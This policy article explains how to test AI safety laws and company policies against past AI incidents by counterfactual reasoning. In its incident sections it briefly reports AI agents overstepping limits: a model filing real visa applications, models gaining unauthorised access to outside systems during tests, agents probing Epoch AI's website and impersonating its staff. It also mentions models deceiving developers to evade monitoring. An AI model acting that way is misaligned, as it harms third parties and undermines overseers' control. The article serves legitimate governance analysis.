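# Testing AI safety rules against past incidents

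## What the analysis asks and which rules it tests

Testing an AI safety rule against a past incident is a way to estimate the rule's value. The analyst takes an incident, meaning a documented event in which an AI system caused or contributed to actual harm, and works out what would have gone differently if the rule had applied at the time. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Analysts have many incidents to work with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites 362 entries in the public AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

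In an invented example, a welfare agency uses software to score benefit claimants for likely fraud. The scores are wrong for several thousand families, and the agency stops their payments and demands money back. Three years pass before anyone with authority notices. A legislator then proposes a rule requiring agencies to test such software before using it and to have a person check its decisions. The question is whether that rule would have stopped the harm.

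### Four results that "yes" can mean

People who answer "yes" may have any of four results in mind.

The rule might have prevented the harm. A test before launch would have found the error, the agency would have fixed or dropped the software, and no family would have lost a payment. The rule might instead have helped the agency detect the problem sooner. If a caseworker checking decisions had spotted the pattern after two months, a few hundred families would have been harmed instead of several thousand. The rule might only have required the agency to report the problem. A regulator would have received a notice, and other agencies with the same software might have been warned, but the families in this case would have been no better off. Or the rule might have provided a remedy, such as a court order for repayment years later.

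Public debate confuses these partly because one statute often contains provisions of several kinds, and its sponsors call the whole package "protection". It helps to examine each provision separately. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, requires AI developers to report certain incidents and lets the state's Attorney General seek penalties. The Act does not compensate injured people, because the penalties go into a fund of the Attorney General's office and the Act creates no private right to sue.

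For each rule and incident, the analyst gives one of four verdicts (prevented, detected sooner, reported only, or no effect) and a degree of confidence. The scale leaves out remedy because compensation comes after the harm and does not change whether it happened. A rule that only provides compensation therefore gets "no effect", with the remedy noted alongside. The threat of having to pay might well have made the agency more careful in the first place, but that is a claim about prevention and needs its own evidence.

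### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds providers, who put an AI system or model on the EU market, and deployers, who use one in their work. Its strictest part is a list of banned uses. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

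Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding on welfare benefits. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, and design systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must use the system as instructed and supervise it. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

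Older systems get further relief. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin escapes them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The welfare agency in the example could thus run its software for more than three and a half years from now without meeting a single high-risk duty, provided it left the design alone. (Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply to it.)

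The Act's other main target is the general-purpose model with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models. A model falls into this category if its training reaches 10^25 computing operations or if it is designated individually. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four extra duties for providers of these models: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the power to fine providers for breaking them followed a year later.

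Enforcement of the Act is uneven. National market surveillance authorities, which police most of the Act, gained their powers on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), enforcement can begin only once member states have set those authorities up. At EU level, the Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which can now impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on operators it supervises.

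### The California, New York and Illinois laws

Three US states have passed very similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The laws place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and comply with it. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each model and report critical safety incidents, though in Illinois only a large developer faces a civil penalty for failing to report.

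Both key terms are narrow. In the Illinois text, a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is any of these:

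- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

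Only deception can trigger the reporting duty before anyone is harmed, so the duty will seldom be rated higher than "reported only" for the incident at hand, and prevention would have to come from the framework.

The laws differ in ways that can change a verdict. The comparison below draws on the Illinois text and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
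|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

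All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

As of December 2026, only California's law is in effect, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) confirms. New York's will follow soon. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports a new enforcement team and a registration deadline of 1 January. So when an incident occurred in the summer of 2026, such as the July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California's law was already in effect but the other two were not. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would, if passed, override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

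A rule's scope is the set of systems, actors and activities to which it applies, and it can depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers of the models in the second group would have duties under the EU's rules but not under California's. An incident can therefore fall outside a rule's scope because of a training total that the developer may never have published.

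Even good secondary summaries of these laws are not reliable enough to work from. CSIS says Illinois has a 15-day reporting deadline, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours. CSIS also says California's law starts in January 2027, a year later than the actual date. An analyst who relied on either figure would get some verdicts wrong.

### NIST guidance and company safety policies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can adopt it voluntarily. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding which risks to act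 on and acting on them. The generative AI profile, a companion document published in July 2024, applies the same functions to systems that produce text, images or code. It lists twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with weapons, and suggests actions for each.

Both documents remain voluntary in December 2026, and no authority checks whether organisations that claim to follow them do so. They can still become binding indirectly. The state laws require a large frontier developer to describe how it incorporates national standards into its framework, and a developer that includes NIST's recommendations in its framework must follow them.

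In a company safety policy, a developer publicly commits to safeguards that depend on what its models can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises stronger security or limits on release if a model has it. Twenty companies signed a common version, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024. They have not kept to it especially well. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic the best grade, a B–, and other leading developers a C or worse.

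These promises are becoming legally enforceable. Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to bring a civil action against a large developer that breaks its own published framework. New York's law will have a similar effect from January 2027, and Illinois's from 2028. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends starting with mandatory transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The drawback is that each company writes the standard it has to meet, so a company that promises little has few commitments the state can enforce.

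### What "had the rule been in force" means

The phrase asks for a different supposition depending on the kind of rule.

For a binding law, the analyst assumes that the text applied on the day of the incident and that an authority was ready to enforce it. The analyst must also choose and write down how the regulated party would have responded, which is called the compliance assumption. Analysts usually assume full and sincere obedience, mostly because they don't notice they are making an assumption.

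For a voluntary code, the analyst must also check that the company had signed it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes two layers of EU rules. The Act itself requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Suppose a provider reports a serious cybersecurity breach after twelve days. If it signed the Code, it missed the deadline by a week. If it did not, the analyst has to argue whether twelve days is "undue", and reasonable lawyers will disagree. The Commission accepts the Code as a way of showing compliance with the Act, which gives providers a reason to sign but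 does not oblige them to.

Analysts can often test a company's own policy without a counterfactual, because the policy was already public when the harm occurred. They ask whether the company followed it and, if so, why the harm happened anyway. They need a counterfactual only to test a stricter policy or a later version of the same one.

Voluntary texts are the norm in much of the world. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. An analyst who treats guidance as binding will credit these governments with a lot of protection that nobody is obliged to provide.

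### Who makes these analyses

Legislators test rules against past incidents to justify a new bill or to amend an existing law. The EU's new ban on intimate imagery is an example of the second. In the Omnibus, lawmakers cited the widespread use of "nudification" apps as the reason for amending the list of prohibited practices, which implies that the original list would not have dealt with the apps adequately.

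Regulators want to know whether a threshold is set correctly. Illinois law requires this kind of review. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed and any changes it recommends to the Act.

Companies do counterfactual analysis after something has gone wrong, sometimes because they must. A provider that has signed the EU Code must give the AI Office a root cause analysis of each serious incident, including any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. This covers about half of what a counterfactual analysis needs, and the company holds most of the evidence. But the company also has an interest in finding that the safeguard it has just added would have prevented the incident.

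Advocates for and against a bill choose which past harms to cite. Their reasoning about those harms may still be sound, but a string of "prevented" verdicts from a campaign is weak evidence of how the rule would do on incidents the campaign left out.

Scholars tend to be more interested in the gaps. In 2026, Gomez and colleagues compared incident reporting under California's law and the EU AI Act. According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, they found no duty to report near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. CSIS did a small test of scope on an earlier draft of New York's bill. That draft would have covered cheaper models made by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), and its drafters probably had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind. It might not have covered an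 equally capable small model made by another technique. Legislators later dropped the clause.

### The steps of the method

Whoever does the analysis, and for whatever reason, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose the incident, and record why this one. The reason should not be that the rule does well on it.
2. Establish what happened: the sequence of events, who knew what and when, and which facts are still in dispute.
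3. State the rule in its exact wording, with the version and the date from which it supposedly applied. Say whether it is a law, a voluntary code or a company's promise.
4. Check the scope. Did the rule cover this system, this actor and this activity?
5. Check the trigger, the condition that makes the duty take effect, such as a capability level or a number of deaths. Was it met, and was that before the harm or after?
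6. Write down the compliance assumption. Try at least one less flattering than full obedience.
7. Trace each step from the duty to the averted harm: what the party would have done, what it would have learned, who would have acted on it, and whether there was still time.
8. Correct for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Ask what a competent person would have concluded from the information available then.
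9. Give the verdict (prevented, detected sooner, reported only or no effect) with a degree of confidence. For "no effect", name the step at which the rule failed.
10. Apply the same rule to comparable systems that harmed nobody, and count the false alarms, the cases in which it would have blocked or flagged them.

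## Choosing the incidents and establishing what happened

Most analysts find their incidents in a public database, the best known of which is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Booth (2026) describes it in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports: members of the public submit news stories, and editors decide which become numbered incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, ending at 1618. The AIID has since reached at least Incident 1803.

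The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a collection about ten times as large, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Software compiles it from the news, and AI writes each event's summary and the reason for including it. A third collection, the AIAAIC repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes submissions from the public.

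A database entry mostly points to other sources, so for evidence the analyst needs official inquiries, court files or companies' own reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a company report from October about an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The model found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the State Department processed. The White House then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the incident practices that US agencies published that month are voluntary. Companies still decided how, when and what to report at the end of November, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

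Outsiders have also begun to publish what they see. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* documents AI agents' activity on the open internet. One post from October lists both the model and its operator as unknown, so the case can't be used to test a rule because nobody can tell whether the rule covered them.

### What counts as an incident

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compare definitions of an AI incident. The definitions differ mainly on whether an incident requires actual harm.

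The AIID accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", so it includes near misses and does not require proof. AIAAIC's definition also covers potential harm, but the event must have become public and must be sudden, which fits a data breach better than a scoring system that wrongs people for years. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Its monitor also lists hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies this definition loosely. The hazards for 10 November 2026 include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, though no one can test a safety rule on a forecast.

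The analyst therefore has to sort the entries again. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) provides a usable scale with four stages: a hazard (a flaw in the system), a situation (the flawed system interacts with the outside world), a near miss and a harm event. Only a harm event counts as an incident here. Hoefer reports no harm from the visa applications, so they would be a near miss at most.

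Near misses are still worth testing, but they should be counted separately, because "prevented" then means only that the rule would have stopped the event, not that it would have spared anyone harm. Including near misses can also determine a rule's result in advance. For example, the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so its reporting duty will be scored "no effect" on every near miss.

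### How the record skews the verdicts

Press coverage largely determines which incidents the databases contain. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* says that the AIID probably undercounts incidents for this reason. The mix of cases is a bigger problem for testing rules than the undercount. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's summer batch concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched for older Kosovan cases that the foreign press had missed. Only eight are in the group for public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, where a welfare case would go. Another 27 are scams and impersonations. Atherton says that these clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

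If an analyst tested the EU's high-risk duties on the whole batch, the duties would look nearly irrelevant, since most of the cases involve fraudsters, propagandists and careless lawyers rather than high-risk systems. The same duties might do well on a batch chosen by an editor who had recently read a lot about benefit offices.

Trends over time are no more reliable. Booth reports that incidents in the AIID rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, while the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Editors also keep adding old cases, such as a wrongful arrest from June 2021 that received its incident number in 2026. If an analyst credits a rule with a fall in last year's count, cases added over the next year may erase that fall.

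When a company's own testing finds a fault before release, there is no harm, no news story and usually no public record. Incident databases therefore contain the failures of existing safeguards and very few of their successes. This makes safeguards already in use look worse than they are, and proposed safeguards, which have had no chance to fail yet, look better by comparison.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harms can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. McGregor, who founded the AIID, had hoped companies would contribute to a shared pool of incident data, but eight years on they mostly haven't.

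Even AI companies sometimes miss failures by their own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but took months to discover and disclose them. Harm that nobody notices never enters a database, so testing rules against recorded incidents probably undervalues those whose main benefit is earlier detection.

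Incident counts also depend on how openly companies report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour by AI agents, took 24 cases from public documents, and 21 of them came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models). This doesn't justify concluding that Anthropic's safety policy fails seven times as often as OpenAI's. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, but nobody can make such an estimate for AI incidents while companies choose what to disclose.

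Famous cases get more than their share of attention. The AIID links twelve reports to the Hugging Face breach, six to an OpenAI agent's reported intrusion into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and one to another agent's reported compromise of an internal OpenAI server. Analysts naturally pick the most widely reported case, but famous cases tend to be severe, so they meet harm thresholds that ordinary cases miss. Legislators also write rules with famous cases in mind, as the EU's did with "nudification" apps, so a rule tends to do well on the case that prompted it.

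Finally, several public reports can describe the same failure. Irregular, which builds test environments for AI models, states in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a series of public disclosures by its customers all concerned one underlying issue. An analyst who treats each disclosure as a separate incident would count a single "prevented" verdict three or four times.

### One case, every case of a type, or a random sample

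A landmark case offers the best evidence. The analyst can follow a duty through the organisation and find the step at which it would have worked or failed, which is very useful to someone redrafting the rule. But one case cannot show how often the rule would work, and the choice of case is open to abuse.

Taking every case of a type removes some of that freedom. To test a rule that police must corroborate a facial recognition match before an arrest, the analyst would collect every reported wrongful arrest that followed such a match, though unreported ones would still be missing. Atherton's summer batch alone contains two, from Maryland and Florida. Comparing the cases can show where the rule works. It may prevent an arrest where a detective skipped a check, but not where a witness confirmed the wrong face. The analyst has to define the type before looking at how the rule performs, because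 it is easy to narrow "wrongful arrests" until only the rule's successes remain.

Only a random sample can support an estimate of the percentage of incidents that a rule would have prevented. If an analyst draws 50 incidents at random and judges that the rule would have prevented ten, the estimate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 per cent. That interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to incidents in the database, with all the biases described above, and assumes that every verdict is correct. Many verdicts will be wrong, because a randomly drawn entry often rests on one short news story. Larger samples are possible, and one study scored 480 incidents against the EU AI Act and NIST guidance, but nobody can investigate that many as thoroughly as an inquiry investigates one.

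For most purposes, analysts should test the rule on a sample of incidents to see which kinds it covers, and then on a few well-documented ones to see whether it would have worked. They should write down how they will select incidents before reading the files, and merge duplicates before counting.

### The facts a verdict needs

A verdict depends on five kinds of fact.

- A timeline. "Detected sooner" means nothing without the date on which someone did detect the problem, and the dates on which the harm began and ended.
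- Who knew what, and when. If managers already knew that the software was wrong and kept using it, a duty to test it would have told them nothing new.
- Which safeguards existed, and whether they were switched on. In the four Anthropic cases, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests. A rule about safeguards on released products would have had no effect.
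- The technical causes. A configuration error had connected those models to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access.
- The organisational causes, such as who approved the system, who was supposed to watch it and why they didn't.

Analysts commonly make mistakes about which safeguards were in place. News stories seldom mention the tests that a company ran, so an analyst may assume that it ran none and wrongly give a rule requiring tests the verdict "prevented". A missing fact should instead lower the analyst's confidence in the verdict.

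Evidence of organisational causes is the hardest to obtain, but testing most of the rules requires it, because the EU's high-risk duties, the state laws' frameworks and the Govern function of the NIST AI RMF are all meant to change how organisations behave. Sidhu and colleagues list the records that would help: changes made after launch, registers of the risks a company assumed, oversight structures, and the routes by which staff seek approval or raise concerns. Outsiders rarely see any of these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reporting relies on public information, which leaves out much of what an investigator needs to find causes.

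Some facts about an incident also emerge late, so each verdict should be dated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own, a near miss in the terms used here. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and traced them to AI agents under test. The first report set out what had happened, but AISI (2026) published its analysis of why the model had misbehaved only on 23 October, almost three months after the discovery. Anyone who gave a verdict in September had to guess at the reason.

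### Grading the sources

The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of source supplies. A careful company report can beat a lazy inquiry.

| Source | Timeline | Who knew what | Safeguards | Technical causes | Organisational causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item or database entry | Rough | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Complaint in a lawsuit | As alleged | As alleged | As alleged | Sometimes | As alleged |
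| Company's own report | Usually | Partly | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
| Outside investigation by agreement with the company | Usually | Partly | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Evidence produced at trial | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| Full official inquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Court files appear twice because a complaint contains one side's allegations, while a trial can bring out internal emails and test results. A settlement usually ends the case before that happens. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, argues that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions open. A full inquiry can compel people to testify and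 hand over documents, but governments very rarely hold one. The best-documented AI incidents are therefore mostly public-sector scandals, including the Dutch and Australian welfare cases.

### A voluntary account that includes organisational causes

Two reports from 13 November 2026 are better than their place in the table suggests: Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and one from Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models. In October, AI agents in a Trajectory test probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI counts three separate events and says the agents reached no private data, so this was a near miss.

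Neely (2026) summarises both accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory had set the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Its attempt to redirect them to a local copy of the site failed. Trajectory also disclosed an organisational cause, a gap in oversight that opened when a manager went on medical leave.

An analyst who had only the technical facts would test rules about isolating agents from the internet. Knowing that the manager was absent makes it possible to test rules about supervision as well. A common rule, that every test must have a named supervisor, would probably have made no difference, because Trajectory seems to have had one. To help, the rule would have had to require cover for absences.

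Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for companies that run such tests: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards. Requiring consent could have prevented the first event only if Trajectory had foreseen that its agents would go to Epoch AI's site. After the first event, Trajectory no longer needed foresight to expect this, so a duty to stop and ask would plausibly have prevented the second and third events. Monitoring is rated "detected sooner", provided that someone was there to do it. The reporting standard would normally be rated "reported only", but it would have made no difference here because both organisations published without it.

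Two accounts of the same events are also easier to check than one. Epoch AI could see what reached its website, but only Trajectory could know about the leave. Neely concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open, and thinks they stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. A company doesn't face that pressure when nobody outside it witnessed the failure.

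## Stating the rule and how far it would have been obeyed

Once the analyst knows what happened, they need to identify the rule just as carefully, because its name can refer to more than one text. "The EU AI Act" has meant three different texts since 2021, and conduct that one forbids can be legal under another. "A responsible scaling policy" is even vaguer, because several companies have one and keep rewriting it.

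### Which text

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned four kinds of practice. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that the ban on social scoring covered only systems used by or for public authorities, and found the reason for this limit unclear. According to the European Parliament's summary of the negotiations, *Artificial intelligence act*, member states extended the ban to private companies in their December 2022 position and added a filter to keep systems unlikely to cause serious harm out of the high-risk category.

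The proposal regulated AI by its use, so it placed no duties on providers merely for offering general-purpose models. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces how negotiators added such duties between November 2021 and December 2023. The Omnibus of July 2026 then postponed the high-risk duties, banned "nudification" apps and narrowed some definitions. For example, AI that only makes a product more efficient or convenient no longer counts as a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger people (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

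The table shows how the three texts would apply to four invented incidents, all dated 3 December 2026. The first column shows the results if the 2021 proposal had become law unchanged.

| Incident | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | Act after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private firm scores people's trustworthiness from unrelated social media posts, and landlords turn them away | Not banned | Banned | Banned |
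| Hiring software launched in September 2026 wrongly rejects women | High-risk duties apply | High-risk duties apply | No high-risk duties yet, and later only if the design changes significantly |
| An app makes nude images of real people without their consent | Not banned | Not banned | Banned since the day before |
| A very capable general-purpose model causes serious harm through many different products | No duties on the model's provider as such | Provider must evaluate the model, reduce risks and report | Same as the 2024 Act |

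Anthropic's policy has also changed a lot. The September 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Suppose a model passes a danger threshold before the matching safeguards are finished, the company carries on, and harm follows. An analyst could reasonably judge the harm "prevented" under the 2023 text, because the company should have stopped, but under the 2026 text would have to find some other commitment that could have prevented it.

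### Date, guidance and enforcer

A duty can exist before anyone can enforce it. The EU's duties on general-purpose models were in this position until August 2026. According to Uuk, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order fixes or withdrawal from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If a model caused harm in July 2026 and had been released in June 2025, its provider did not yet have to comply. If it had been released in September 2025, the provider had to comply, but the Commission could not yet enforce the duties.

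Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole of the voluntary Code of Practice, Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Official guidance can change a rule's scope as much as an amendment does. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight is arguably covered by the law's wording but not by the city's rules.

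Some guidance does not exist yet. The European Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the high-risk duties with existing product law, and until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after launch. If nobody has settled the meaning of an unclear word, the analyst should try both readings. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found such a word in the draft ban on social scoring, which depended partly on whether the data came from an unrelated "context". Credit card records and welfare payments share a context if the word means money, but not if it means dealings with the state.

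A usable statement of a rule might read: "Article 14 of the EU AI Act (human oversight), 2024 wording, applying from 2 August 2026 as first planned; no harmonised standards available; national authority not yet set up; software first used in September 2026." Writing out this detail is tedious, but it prevents many arguments later.

### Changing the past as little as possible

When we suppose that a rule applied when it did not, we imagine a different past, and many different pasts would fit. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of how to choose among them in *Counterfactuals* (1973). He compared "possible worlds", meaning complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. In his account, "If the rule had applied, the harm would not have happened" is true if some world with the rule and without the harm is closer to ours than any world with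 both the rule and the harm.

Lewis explained closeness further in a 1979 paper. Roughly, the closest worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the supposed event, diverge through one small, local change, and then follow the same laws of nature as ours. Their resemblance to our world after that counts for little.

An analyst following Lewis keeps history unchanged until just before the rule is adopted. If a bill failed by two votes, the analyst supposes that two legislators voted the other way. The analyst should not imagine a decade of greater public worry about AI, enough to pass the bill easily, because the worry alone would have made companies more careful and the analyst would credit the rule for it. Vetoed bills are convenient because the analyst has to change only one decision, such as the governor's veto of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California safety bill.

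Lewis also distinguished "would" from "might". If the harm is averted in only some of the closest worlds, the rule might have prevented it, but it is wrong to say that it would have. Many "prevented" verdicts should be read as "might have prevented" and carry low confidence.

Closeness is vague, as Lewis accepted, and two honest analysts can rank the same worlds differently. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin offered more practical tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Their six criteria for counterfactual arguments about history all apply to AI rules.

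Clarity requires stating exactly what changes and what follows. "With the Act in force, claimants would have been protected" is too vague. "If the agency had had to measure the software's error rate before launch, it would not have stopped these families' payments" is specific enough that evidence could show it to be false.

The steps of the argument must be **cotenable**, meaning compatible with each other and with the supposed change. To test the EU's high-risk duties on an incident from autumn 2026, an analyst would naturally suppose that the Omnibus had not postponed them. But legislators postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready, and in the closest world without the Omnibus they are still not ready. The analyst therefore cannot also suppose that companies had standards to follow and inspectors to worry about. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been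 published* (2026) describes a more coherent alternative, the Commission's original plan to start the duties only after confirming that the standards were available. If that plan had been adopted, though, the duties might not have started by autumn 2026.

**Historical consistency** requires the argument to change as few well-established facts as possible, which is close to Lewis's advice. Moving the start date of an adopted law changes less than inventing a law that no parliament has debated.

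**Theoretical consistency.** The argument should fit what is known about how people and organisations behave. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of Local Law 144, cites economic work on self-reporting which finds that firms have reason to publish results only when they lose less by publishing than by withholding. A verdict that relies on a company publishing evidence against itself therefore needs a specific reason to expect that company to do so.

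The argument should also be statistically consistent, meaning that it fits known rates of compliance. If few firms obey a certain kind of rule, the analyst cannot just assume that the firm in question would have obeyed it.

The argument should be projectable, meaning that it implies something that can be checked elsewhere. If bias audits make employers give up biased software, there should be employers in New York City who gave up theirs after an audit found it biased.

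### Rules that change behaviour before the incident

Making the smallest possible change to the past often leaves too little time for the rule to have any effect. If the rule took effect the day before the harm began, nobody would have had time to comply, and nearly every rule would score "no effect". But if it had been in force for five years, the agency might have bought different software or never automated the decision. The incident would then not have happened in any recognisable form, and it would be hard to say what effect the rule had on it.

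One employer in the *Null Compliance* study told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools more widely but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law therefore kept the software away from applicants in the city, though it did nothing for applicants elsewhere. An analyst who assumed the software stayed in use, and asked only whether an audit would have found a fault, would miss this effect.

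Long notice can also make things worse. High-risk systems launched before the EU's start date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas explains that if one unit is lawfully on the market by then, every later unit of the same type and model is exempt too. A company that knows the date years ahead therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, possibly even those that would fix a flaw.

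The best compromise is probably to use the real law's notice period. New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays, so a test of a similar law might allow about a year and a half. The analyst lets behaviour change during that time only in ways that some evidence supports. If short and long notice lead to different verdicts, both verdicts belong in the write-up.

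### Three compliance assumptions

The analyst then has to suppose how well the regulated party would have obeyed. Three assumptions cover most of the range:

- Full compliance: the party does what the rule is meant to achieve, competently and in good faith.
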